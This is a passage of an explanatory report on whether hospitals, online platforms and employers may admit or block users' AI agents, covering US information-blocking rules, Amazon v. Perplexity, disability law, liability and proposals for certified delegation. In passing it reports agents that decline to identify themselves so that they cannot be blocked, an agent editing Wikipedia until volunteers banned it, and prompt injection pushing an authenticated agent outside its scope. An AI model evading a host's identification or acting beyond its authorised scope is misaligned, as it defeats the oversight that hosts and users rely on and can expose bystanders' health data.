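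The *information blocking* ban is broader. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, hospitals, doctors and the makers of certified record systems may not do things likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. A hospital or doctor breaks the ban only if it knows its conduct is unreasonable. The ban also has exceptions, and a hospital that wanted to block agents would probably rely on the security exception.

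To use this exception, the hospital has to show that the block directly protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of health information, addresses a specific risk, and is applied consistently and without discrimination. It also needs either a written security policy based on the risks it has identified or a finding, on the facts of the case, that no reasonable alternative would interfere less. A separate exception lets the hospital act against an app that is slowing its systems down, but only for as long as necessary.

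A hospital has a decent argument under these tests if it refuses all software that signs in with a patient's password, explains that it can't tell agents from thieves, and offers a working FHIR connection. Its argument is weak if it blocks patients' agents but lets a business partner's software sign in the same way. The hospital would struggle to justify turning away a FHIR app just because it distrusts the developer, although it may give the patient an accurate warning. These tests don't determine whether the patient or the connector's maker breaks computer-misuse law by ignoring a block.

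HTI-5, a rule ONC proposed in December 2025, would have given agents firmer support by stating in the definitions of "access" and "use" that both include automated means, such as autonomous AI. It would also have tightened the exceptions, as McDermott explains in *ASTP’s HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions*.

Makers of record systems opposed this part. According to Innovaccer's *HTI-5 and the Future of Health Data Infrastructure*, they argued that they need to limit which technologies connect to their products and on what terms. Innovaccer has a stake in the dispute because it sells software that depends on data from those products, but the trade body's own statement confirms that its members had objected to the changes.

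The final HTI-5 rule came out on 26 October 2026. It drops 14 of the certification programme's 60 requirements and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but leaves the information-blocking rules unchanged. ONC postponed its proposed changes to those rules but did not reject them. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of electronic health records, welcomed the extra time to consider them.

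Hospitals shouldn't read the delay as permission to block every agent. ONC said its new wording would *emphasise* that the definitions include automation, which suggests it thinks they already do. It had also recently published guidance on when interfering with automated tools could count as information blocking, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Patients don't gain a right to use a password connector either, because a hospital can still rely on the security exception. Until ONC finishes the rule or someone brings a test case, a hospital's lawyers can defend either allowing or blocking an agent that uses the portal as if it were the patient.

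The European Union has settled more of this, but its rules start later. Its European Health Data Space regulation came into force in March 2025. Patients' main rights apply from March 2029 for prescriptions and patient summaries, and from March 2031 for lab results, scans and discharge reports. Patients will be able to see who has viewed their records, and to let someone else view all or part of them for a limited time. The regulation lets patients authorise "natural persons", so a daughter can be a proxy but an AI agent apparently can't. If the daughter used her own agent, the password problem would arise again.

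### Do patients need more than the approved routes offer?

Kristen Valdes has had to use over 40 portals to manage the care of her daughter, who sees specialists in several states for a rare disease. Many of the portals run the same software but require separate accounts, she said at a conference covered in Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). Valdes has a product to sell as chief executive of b.well. But if each portal takes five minutes to open and check, one round takes more than three hours, and few parents could keep that up without help.

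Part of the patients' case is that an agent can answer questions about their records that a portal isn't designed to answer. OpenKP's makers give examples, such as which lab values have drifted over 18 months, or whether the record contains a diagnosis the patient doesn't recognise. These are good questions, and the second could catch a serious error. But an approved app could answer most of them from the standard data, so they don't justify giving an agent the patient's password unless the hospital's FHIR connection is broken or incomplete.

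The case for letting an agent act in the portal is stronger than the case for limiting it to reading. evestel's *What Happens When a Patient Has More Processing Power* describes how renewing a prescription usually goes. The pharmacy says it needs the doctor's authorisation, the doctor's office puts the patient on hold, nobody calls back, and she runs out and misses doses. An agent that tracked her supply and requested the renewal in time would prevent this, while an app that can only read could not make the request. She can press the refill button herself, but the patients who most need an agent are often too ill or overwhelmed to do so.

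Hospitals can rightly reply that they need to know who is asking, because a refill request or a message creates clinical work. They can also rightly say that a missing function should be provided safely, not through a shared password. But hospitals and their suppliers decide whether to build that safe alternative, and it costs money. *The Iceberg Fallacy* (Keeler, 2026) points out that the maker of every new interface has to maintain it for years.

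Keeler thinks this cost makes paid automation of ordinary screens inevitable, and the same reasoning applies to patients. If nobody builds agents an interface for refills, they will use the page made for people. Hospitals can hardly object to the software itself, since some healthcare organisations are attracted to OpenClaw for their own paperwork, as Halamka and Cerrato describe in *Can Healthcare Providers “Claw” Their Way Out of Their Administrative Burdens?*

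Refill requests would be a good place to start. They are short, the drug is already on the patient's list, and a clinician or pharmacist can check them. Free-text messages are harder, because an agent can put anything in them and a nurse has to read it all. A hospital that let approved apps request refills would remove one of the best reasons for handing over a password, and would then be much more justified in refusing password connectors. If it bans them and offers nothing else, some patients will probably use them anyway, as its own doctors did with WhatsApp.

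## Can an institution lawfully keep a visitor's agent out?

In the United States, an institution can usually forbid visitors to use AI agents on its premises or in its systems. Taking action against the company behind an agent is harder, at least if the agent runs on the visitor's own device. The main case on this, Amazon v. Perplexity, concerns shopping and isn't finished. An institution may have to make exceptions to a ban, especially for disabled people who use an agent to remember, hear or speak.

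### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional assistant. A customer who is signed in to Amazon can tell the assistant to find and buy a product, and it acts inside her password-protected account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text identifying the software, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon argued in its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, that agents must identify themselves so that it can check that they don't put its customers at risk.

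Amazon tried to keep Perplexity's AI assistant out of customers' accounts with technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal computer-misuse law, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the assistant from those accounts while the case continued. She thought the question was close, but in her view Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, and had only the customer's. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order never took effect because courts put it on hold during the appeal.

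On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, vacated the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. The outcome of the appeal depended on the word "accessed".

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the court understood the software. Comet runs on the customer's computer and fetches the page from Amazon, as any browser would. Comet's assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The assistant then carries them out in the customer's browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court concluded that the customer accesses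 Amazon, with the assistant's help.

The court also held that the assistant itself could not be the intruder. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the CFAA is a criminal statute, courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that under Amazon's reading, customers could face prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

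According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, since it included the possibility that the assistant would not choose the best price. A hospital could probably present stronger evidence, because a wrong message about a blood thinner is more serious than a shopper paying too much.

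The ruling is more convincing about who enters the site than about who decides what happens there. The EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, agrees with the court that users operate the tool. But when a customer asks for batteries, Perplexity's servers may select the product and make every click through to checkout. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users. At some point that nobody has yet defined, the provider becomes the one legally acting.

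### Why Facebook won and Amazon did not

Ten years earlier, in Facebook v. Power Ventures, the same court had ruled against a company that had its users' permission. Power ran a website that gathered people's social-network accounts in one place. In December 2008 it offered users a chance to earn $100 for recruiting friends, and if they agreed, its software caused Facebook to send invitations to their friends. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses.

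The court held in 2016 that Power broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving its letter. It compared the users to someone who lends a friend the key to her safe-deposit box. If the friend arrives at the bank with a shotgun, the bank can refuse him entry despite the owner's permission. The district judge in Amazon's case reasoned similarly.

The appeals court distinguished the two cases by where the software ran. Cooley explains that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. Everything Perplexity does on Amazon, by contrast, goes through the customer's computer.

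Patients' agents could fall on either side of this line. The MyChart connector for OpenClaw runs on the patient's own computer, so it resembles Comet. An agent that signs in to the portal from its provider's servers looks more like Power, and a hospital that had told the provider to stop would have a stronger case. A nurse reading the agents' messages couldn't tell the two apart. The distinction may make sense for a law against hacking, but it doesn't reliably identify which agents are dangerous, and developers can design around it. Wilson Sonsini already advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit.

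### What the court left open, and what Amazon did next

The opinion is narrow. McCarthy quotes the judges as writing that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They decided only what "access" means in the two statutes, for this assistant and on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass. The result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one under closer control by its provider. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

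On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case continued in the district court.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depends on the court's understanding of how the assistant communicates, so it will help Perplexity much less if Amazon proves that understanding wrong.

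The previous evening Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent cannot see passwords. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The notice therefore relied on the shoppers' agreement with Amazon, although Amazon's dispute is with Meta.

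### What a hospital or employer can enforce

A hospital can ban agents in its portal's terms of use, but the patient accepted those terms and the agent's provider probably didn't. If the patient's agent sends 40 unwanted messages and a nurse spends five minutes on each, the hospital loses more than three hours of work, or about $170 at $50 an hour. Suing a patient over that wouldn't be sensible, so the hospital would block the software or suspend the account instead. The rules on information blocking limit both options.

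Tort law may not help much either. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), a former employee sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim of trespass to its computers because the emails had not damaged the system or slowed it down. The court did not count the time staff spent reading them as harm to the computers. A hospital in California would face the same problem if an agent wasted its nurses' time without straining its servers. It could instead accuse the agent's provider of inducing patients to break their contracts with the hospital. That claim would be more plausible if the hospital had already asked the provider in writing to stop, but it is untested for patients' agents.

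Goldman asks whether a website could now use the CFAA against its users. In Power Ventures, the court said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, so a patient who ignores a hospital website's terms is probably not violating it. It is less clear whether she would be if the hospital told her personally to stop and she worked around a block.

Conditions of entry are simpler, because the owner of a building can generally require people to keep agents switched off, and anyone who stays after being told to leave is trespassing. This works well for job applicants and suppliers, but a hospital has much less freedom with patients. Under the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, a hospital that has an emergency department and takes part in Medicare (the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people) must examine anyone who comes for emergency care and stabilise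 any emergency it finds. The Act has no exception for people who refuse to put their phones away. A doctor who abandons an admitted patient because of an app also risks a malpractice claim.

### When the agent is a disability aid

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires businesses open to the public, including private hospitals, to make reasonable changes to their rules when a disabled person needs them for equal access. A business can refuse a change that would fundamentally alter its service. Public hospitals and hospitals that take federal money have similar duties.

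The meaning of "needs" matters for agents because a patient can nearly always manage without one. In Baughman v. Walt Disney World (2012), a woman with muscular dystrophy wanted to use a Segway, a two-wheeled standing scooter, at Disneyland. Disney replied that she could use a wheelchair. The Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that a change is necessary only if the person could not visit at all without it, and expected businesses to consider new technology. It did not require Disney to admit the Segway, because Disney still had the chance to show that Segways were unsafe in its park.

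By this reasoning, a hospital shouldn't refuse to let a patient with a brain injury use her agent on the grounds that she can take notes like everyone else. If the agent records the doctor's instructions and reminds her of them, she has a good case for an exception to a recording ban. Federal regulations for colleges, dating from the 1970s, support her case. A college that takes government money may not ban tape recorders from classrooms, or guide dogs from campus buildings, if the ban limits disabled students' participation. To address lecturers' worries about copyright, the official commentary suggests that students sign a promise not to release the recordings. A hospital could ask for a similar promise.

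A patient who wants her agent to listen all day has a weaker case. A Maine student with autism could not tell his parents about his day, so they wanted him to wear an audio recorder at school. A hearing officer found that the recorder would bring him no demonstrable benefit, and in Pollack v. Regional School Unit 75 (2018) a federal appeals court held that this finding defeated the parents' disability claims. A patient would similarly have to explain how continuous recording would benefit her beyond recording her own consultations.

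The exception should cover only what the disability requires. A deaf patient may need live captions, and someone who has lost her speech may need an agent to speak for her. Neither patient necessarily needs the agent to dispute a bill, but a patient whose disability makes paperwork very difficult might. In a state where everyone must consent to recording, the hospital could tell its staff to agree, but it can't agree on a roommate's behalf.

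### Guide dogs and interpreters

Disability law already has detailed tests for two helpers that come into hospitals with patients. A service animal under the ADA is a dog trained to do particular tasks for a disabled person. (Miniature horses have a separate rule.) If the need isn't obvious, staff may ask only whether the person needs the dog because of a disability and what task it can do. They may not demand papers. They can exclude a dog that isn't housebroken or that is out of control and not corrected by its owner, but they must still offer to serve the owner.

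A hospital can also exclude a dog that poses a real danger, but it has to look at the particular case. In Tamara v. El Camino Hospital (2013), a federal judge in California ruled that a hospital probably could not keep a patient's service dog off its psychiatric ward without assessing the actual risk. Hospitals can keep dogs out of operating theatres, which clearly need to be sterile.

The two questions would work quite well for agents. A patient could answer that she has memory loss and that the agent repeats her medication instructions, without handing over her medical history. The rule on behaviour works less well, because people on the ward would notice a dog barking but can't see an agent sending the roommate's diagnosis to a server. Unlike a dog, an agent may also keep a transcript, so a hospital has good reason to ask a third question, about where the recording goes.

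The rules require a qualified interpreter to interpret effectively, accurately and impartially, and to know any specialised vocabulary. A hospital has to provide one if a deaf patient needs one to communicate effectively, and it can't require her to bring her own. It may rely on an adult companion to interpret only in an emergency, or if the patient asks for this, the companion agrees and the arrangement is appropriate. In Silva v. Baptist Health South Florida (2017), deaf patients complained that a hospital's video interpreting service kept failing. The appeals court held that it was enough for them to show that the hospital had left them less able to exchange medically relevant information with staff, without showing a wrong diagnosis or a bad outcome.

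An agent that adds its own advice or gets a drug name wrong would fail the interpreter test, even if it translates fluently. But the test governs the help that a hospital provides and relies on, so it doesn't by itself allow the hospital to take a captioning app away from a deaf patient who finds it useful. The dog questions are a better model for deciding whether a patient may keep her agent, while the interpreter test is better for deciding whether a surgeon may rely on it when asking for consent to an operation.

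A hospital can sometimes offer its own aid instead of admitting a patient's AI agent. The ADA's list of aids that a business may have to supply includes notetakers and live transcription. A private hospital should consult the patient but makes the final choice, as long as the aid works. A public hospital must give primary consideration to the aid the patient requests. A hospital with a good captioning service might therefore be able to refuse an app that uploads everything, but it will have trouble defending a refusal if its own service takes two days to arrange. No court appears to have decided whether a hospital must admit a patient's AI agent as a disability aid.

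### Visitors and support persons

Hospitals that take part in Medicare must let patients choose their visitors, including a partner, relative or friend. A hospital may restrict visits when clinically necessary or otherwise reasonable, but it must put the restrictions in writing and explain them to patients. It may not discriminate on grounds such as race, religion or disability.

Federal officials took disabled patients' need for support seriously even during the pandemic. In 2020 Hartford Hospital in Connecticut kept visitors away from a 73-year-old woman who had severe short-term memory loss and aphasia, which impairs speech and understanding. After a complaint to the Department of Health and Human Services, the hospital agreed to let support persons in to help her communicate, and Connecticut ordered other hospitals to make similar exceptions.

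An agent can do some of what those relatives did, such as reminding the patient what the doctor said. But the visiting rule protects people, and reading "friend" to include software would be a stretch. The rule is more useful to a daughter who brings an agent when she visits her mother. The hospital can ask the daughter to switch the agent off, and the mother's right to visitors doesn't obviously include her daughter's phone. If the daughter refuses, the hospital would have to show that barring her from the ward is a reasonable restriction. That is easier if she has recorded the patient in the next bed than if she has only looked up a drug. The Connecticut case also suggests that a hospital shouldn't turn away a support person because the patient has an app that can take notes.

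### Recording bans at work

US labour law limits what employers can forbid their own staff to do. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, whether or not they have a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions. This can include making recordings, for example to document a safety hazard.

Whole Foods, a supermarket chain, banned employees from recording conversations without a manager's approval. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, found the ban unlawful in 2015 because it was broad enough to discourage protected activity, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2017. The same year, a different appeals court allowed a recording ban at T-Mobile, a phone company. Hospitals have more freedom to restrict recording than either company. In 2011, the Board accepted a ban on photographing patients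 and hospital property at Flagstaff Medical Center in Arizona because of the hospital's interest in patients' privacy.

In its 2023 Stericycle decision, the Board held that a work rule is presumptively unlawful if an employee could reasonably read it as restricting these rights. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it serves a substantial interest that a narrower rule could not. The Board has changed its test for work rules several times as its membership changed, so an employer should check the current one before drafting a ban.

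A hospital could probably forbid nurses from using personal agents that record patients. A ban on all AI note-taking at work, including in a break-room conversation about staffing, would be legally riskier. Nurses who use an agent to collect colleagues' complaints about shifts might have the same protection as nurses who use a notebook, though no court seems to have ruled on this. Patients don't have this protection, because the Act covers employees.

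### How Britain differs

A hospital might have a stronger claim in Britain than in America that an agent's provider broke computer-misuse law. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to data, or to enable such access, knowing the access is unauthorised. Authorisation must come from someone entitled to control access. Perplexity won in America because it did not itself "access" Amazon. In Britain a prosecutor could argue that a provider in its position enabled unauthorised access, even though the software ran on the user's machine. The provider would reply that the user is entitled to see her own account. British courts have not settled the point for AI agents.

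Permission to use a system doesn't cover every use of it. In DPP v Lennon (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. He argued that anyone with an email address consents to receiving email. The High Court held that this implied consent doesn't extend to a flood of messages meant to disrupt the system. A patient's agent that sends a surgery ten clumsy questions is far from sending such a flood, and the patient presumably doesn't intend any disruption.

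British hospitals have comparable duties to disabled patients. The Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to plan for disabled people's needs in advance and to make reasonable adjustments, which can include providing an aid or changing a rule. In England, a regulation in force since April 2024 requires hospitals to let inpatients have visitors and outpatients bring someone to appointments, except in exceptional circumstances. Like the American rules, it was written with human companions in mind.

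### Who is liable when an admitted agent causes harm?

Suppose a hospital lets a patient use her agent, and the agent wrongly tells a nurse that the patient isn't allergic to penicillin. The nurse gives her penicillin without checking the chart, and she has a severe reaction. Her claim against the hospital would be fairly ordinary, because the nurse had a duty to check and employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. The hospital would argue that the patient was partly at fault for relying on the agent, and in most states such fault could reduce her compensation.

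She might also sue the provider. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a claim that Character.AI, a chatbot app, was a defective product that had contributed to her son's death. The companies later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling. A provider would point to its terms of service, which commonly tell users not to rely on the product for medical decisions. That defence would be awkward for a company that advertises its agent as helpful in hospital.

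If the agent harms someone else, the user is an obvious person to sue, since the agent followed her instructions. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's assistant as a tool also supports holding the user responsible. But a court might well expect less care from a feverish patient than from a company, because she can't test her agent or pay for its mistakes as an airline can.

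The patient may also be bound by what her agent agrees to. Under a 2000 federal law, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. If the patient tells her agent to sort out a bill and it accepts a two-year payment plan, the dispute will be about whether her instruction covered the plan. Shumaker, a law firm, argues more broadly that when a law depends on what somebody "knows" or "intends", courts will have to decide whose knowledge and intent count when an agent acts. The Ninth Circuit announced no general rule on this.

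A roommate whose diagnosis ends up in a transcript might sue the agent's user or provider for invading his privacy. HIPAA gives individuals no right to sue the hospital, but federal officials can penalise it. In 2016 NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital paid $2.2 million to settle a case over letting a television crew film two patients without their authorisation.

That hospital had invited the crew in, and a hospital that fails to notice a patient's phone faces much less legal risk. The risk probably grows if the hospital knows that an agent is recording a shared room and does nothing, or if it formally approves the agent. It would be a mistake for a hospital to try to limit this risk by not asking about agents, because it then couldn't protect the roommate, and he could argue that it should have known. No court appears to have decided how to divide responsibility between a patient, her agent's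 provider and the hospital that let the agent in.

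## Who should decide whether the agent is admitted?

The law only partly settles who should decide, so institutions and legislators have to settle the rest. The decision could rest with the host, which already decides most things on its premises, or with the user, since the agent only does what she may already do herself. Alternatively, the host could be required to admit any agent that meets a published standard but remain free to refuse others.

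Two papers from July 2026 argue against leaving the decision to the host. Pattison and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that users should usually be able to send an agent in their place. Zhang and Xu use an economic model to argue for a published standard. Both papers are about online platforms such as shops and social networks, and hospitals differ from these in ways that strengthen some of the arguments and weaken others.

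### Three principles for admitting agents

Pattison and colleagues' first principle is *delegation*. A person entitled to use a service should be able to use it through an agent that can prove it acts for her, with a strong presumption against blocking the agent. They reason that the agent claims nothing for itself. They compare it to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't make them, where blocking the surrogate blocks the patient's own authority. They also compare it to a web browser, because a website shouldn't make access depend on which browser a visitor prefers.

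One objection is that a website can forbid a customer to lend her account to a friend, so it should be able to forbid an agent too. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something he might otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent was never going to be a customer. That is true of the agent but less clearly true of its provider, which might want the data. They address this with agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. An agent that collects training data for its provider while running an errand for the user has gone beyond what the user authorised, so the principle doesn't protect it.

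The second principle, *transparency*, applies to both hosts and agents. Hosts should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. Otherwise a user whose agent keeps failing can't tell whether the agent or the host is to blame. Agents should identify themselves and the person who authorised them, so that the host can recognise the delegation and honour it. Where a person could have visited anonymously, the agent need only show that somebody authorised it.

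The third is *proportional restriction*: a host may restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk. The restriction has to be likely to reduce that risk, be the mildest measure that would do so as well, and have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. Evidence of the risk can come from actual incidents or from tests that show a credible way for harm to happen. Hospitals would need to rely on tests, since they have few recorded incidents involving patients' agents.

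Pattison and colleagues accept server costs, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as reasons to restrict agents. They also accept that some places, such as online support groups, exist for humans and may keep agents out. They don't accept restrictions based on speculation about what might go wrong, or restrictions meant to lock in customers or keep out competitors. They suspect that protecting advertising revenue is a bad reason too, because people may already use ad blockers.

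### Their replies to critics

Platforms object that they own their computers and shouldn't have to open them to outsiders. American competition law mostly supports them, since the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that a company generally has no duty to help its rivals. Pattison and colleagues don't dispute this, but they want legislators to change the law. They add that screen readers and ad blockers already come between a website and its user, and that the law has long protected both tools.

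Platforms also worry about volume. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent can generate 20 times as much web traffic as a person in answering one query. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles, until the volunteers who review them noticed and banned it. Pattison and colleagues say that proportional restriction permits this kind of ban. A hospital's problem is more like Wikipedia's than like the web traffic problem, because hundreds of such agents would have overwhelmed the volunteers long before the servers, and they could overwhelm the nurses who answer portal messages in the same way.

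Another objection is that a right of access for agents would help the bots that collect training data, which by one estimate produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025. Identification would largely prevent this, since a host could still block any bot that can't show who authorised it.

The replies are weaker on safety. Pattison and colleagues say they defend only authenticated agents that stay within their scope and owe loyalty to their users. But prompt injection can push an authenticated agent outside its scope even when neither the user nor the provider wants that, so making good behaviour a condition of access doesn't guarantee it. Pattison and colleagues concede that solutions will be neither easy nor inevitable, but point to rapid progress and heavy investment. A website's operator might accept that because it can reverse a mistaken purchase, but a hospital can't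 always reverse a mistaken message about a drug.

They also concede that people with better agents may get better deals at the expense of people with worse ones. They reply that platforms already have great power over their users, which agents could reduce.

### Zhang and Xu's model

Zhang and Xu call an account holder's right to delegate to software a *delegation right*. She remains the account holder and can revoke the delegation, and delegating doesn't expand what the account allows. They compare platform control, user control and *certified delegation*. Under certified delegation, a host must admit an agent that meets a standard.

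Their model has a user, an agent provider and a platform, which corresponds to the host. Each invests before they bargain. The user sets up the agent and learns to supervise it, the provider adapts it to the host's systems and builds in safeguards, and the host maintains its security. Because the user and provider have already spent their money, a host that can veto the agent can demand a large share of the benefit. The user and provider expect this, so they invest less, which economists call the *hold-up problem*.

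If all three cooperate, they create a value of

V = B × u^α × a^β × h^γ

Here u, a and h are the investments of the user, the agent provider and the host. The exponents α, β and γ measure how much each investment matters, and B sets the scale. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every investment less than doubles the value.

The agent also imposes a cost through privacy leaks, fraud or overloaded systems:

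K = r / (1 + m × a)

The cost is r if the provider invests nothing and falls as the provider invests more. The number m measures how effective that investment is. The three have a net value of N = V − K to share.

They divide it by the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order. Each party receives the average of what it adds when it joins, which gives these shares:

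- User: (2N + UA + UH − 2AH) / 6
- Provider: (2N + UA + AH − 2UH) / 6
- Host: (2N + UH + AH − 2UA) / 6

UA is what the user and the agent's provider could create without the host, UH is what the user and host could create without the provider, and AH is what the provider and host could create without the user.

The choice between host control and user control changes only UA. UA is zero if the host has a veto. If the user has a right to delegate, UA is λ × B × u^α × a^β, where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the agent works without the host's cooperation. User control therefore raises the user's and the provider's shares by UA/6 each and lowers the host's by UA/3.

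### Dividing 90

The numbers in this example are the author's own, not Zhang and Xu's. Suppose that, before counting the safety cost, the patient, her agent's provider and the hospital together create a value of 90.

If the hospital can veto the agent, and no group smaller than all three parties creates any value, the last party to join adds 90 and the others add nothing. Each party joins last in two of the six possible orders, so each receives (90 + 90) / 6 = 30.

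Now suppose that the user and her agent can create 60 without the hospital's consent, while the other pairs still create nothing.

| Order of joining | User adds | Agent adds | Host adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, agent, host | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Agent, user, host | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| User, host, agent | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Host, user, agent | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Agent, host, user | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Host, agent, user | 90 | 0 | 0 |
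| Total | 240 | 240 | 60 |
| Share (total / 6) | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The right to delegate has moved 20 from the hospital to the other two parties without creating any new value, so a hospital would have a financial reason to oppose that right even if the agent were harmless. Society benefits from the investments that the new shares encourage.

For instance, suppose the provider could spend 12 on improvements that raise the total from 90 to 120, and raise what it and the user can create together without the hospital from 60 to 80. The investment is worth making because it adds 30 to the total. But under the hospital's veto, the provider's share rises only from 30 to 40, so it would lose 2 by investing. Under user control, its share rises from 40 to about 53, so it invests.

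### The roommate's loss

Now suppose that the agent also records the patient in the next bed, who loses 24. The total benefit falls from 90 to 66, but the three negotiating parties still share 90. The provider could prevent the loss by spending 6 on software that stops recording when the doctors move to the next bed. It has no reason to, because it would pay the full 6 and only the roommate would benefit.

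Zhang and Xu's equations understate this problem. Zhang and Xu describe the safety cost as falling partly on third parties, but their equations subtract it from the value that the three parties share, so the provider bears a third of it. In the example, a provider that bore a third of the roommate's loss would buy the software, because spending 6 would save it 8. In practice, the provider bears the roommate's loss only if a law, a contract or a lawsuit makes it pay.

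The same is true of the hospital. If it can veto the agent but doesn't care about the roommate, it will admit the agent and take its 30. Even if the roommate lost 100, more than the agent is worth to everyone else, all three parties would still gain from admitting it. Only a hospital that has to answer for the roommate's loss would refuse. Under user control, that refusal wouldn't protect the roommate, because the user and her agent could proceed without the hospital and create their 60.

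So host control protects bystanders only as well as the host's duties protect them. Those duties are fairly strong in a hospital and probably weaker in a hotel lobby.

### When each arrangement does best

In the model, user control does better when most of the value comes from the user's and provider's investments and the agent works fairly well without the host's help. Host control does better when the host's own systems matter most or the risk to other people is high. No single cutoff separates the two cases, because the result depends on all the model's parameters together.

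Certified delegation makes the choice depend on the agent. A certifier publishes the highest safety cost it will accept, K̄. If an agent's K is no higher than K̄, the host can't refuse it merely because it is software. If K is higher, the host keeps its veto. The provider qualifies by investing at least

a = (r / K̄ − 1) / m

If the cost without safeguards is 12, the limit is 4 and m is 1, the provider has to invest 2 units. With a limit of 2, it would have to invest 5 units, so the required investment rises quickly as the standard gets stricter.

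A provider that qualifies gains the extra UA/6, which is 10 in the example above. If qualifying adds more than 10 to its costs, it will stay uncertified and the hospital's veto will apply. A very strict standard therefore works much like host control, and a very lenient one much like user control. Certification is worth having if the gains in investment and safety exceed the cost of running it. Even a good standard might exclude safe agents made by people who can't afford certification, such as volunteers on some open-source projects.

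Zhang and Xu chose the values in their simulations themselves, so the results are illustrations rather than estimates. In their main example, certified delegation falls 9.5% short of the best possible outcome, compared with 17.5% for user control and 19.5% for host control. These percentages deserve little weight because the published figures don't follow from the equations. Putting the investments listed for the best possible outcome into the formula for V gives about 16.8, but the paper reports 12.39. The reasoning about hold-up doesn't depend on these figures.

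### Who would set the standard?

Certification gives the certifier some of the power the host used to have. Zhang and Xu consider three candidates for certifier. The host knows its systems best but may use the standard to protect its own products. A government agency has more authority and less reason to favour anyone, but may be too slow. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public oversight wherever the host competes with the agents or its refusals affect a whole market.

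Independent auditors would also suit hospitals because a small hospital has no staff to test dozens of agents that change every few weeks, and it would be wasteful for thousands of hospitals to test the same ones.

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would write a version of certified delegation into US law. The June discussion draft would give users of a large online platform the right to appoint an agent, whose provider must first register with the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission may recognise independent certifiers, and it presumes that a certified agent complies with the Act's duties until someone shows otherwise. The agent must follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to her, keep records and not use her data for advertising, and the user can't waive these protections.

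The platform may still set privacy and security standards where it reasonably needs them to address a threat. If it refuses an agent, it must give its reasons to the provider and the Commission, and allow the provider time (provisionally 14 days) to fix the problem. The provider can appeal, and the Commission can overturn a refusal that is arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it doesn't specify who pays when an agent misunderstands its instructions or is manipulated by prompt injection. The bill also doesn't address agents that operate the user's own browser, as Perplexity's shopping assistant does. According to Tech Policy Press, the privacy and security protections the scheme depends on are not yet in place.

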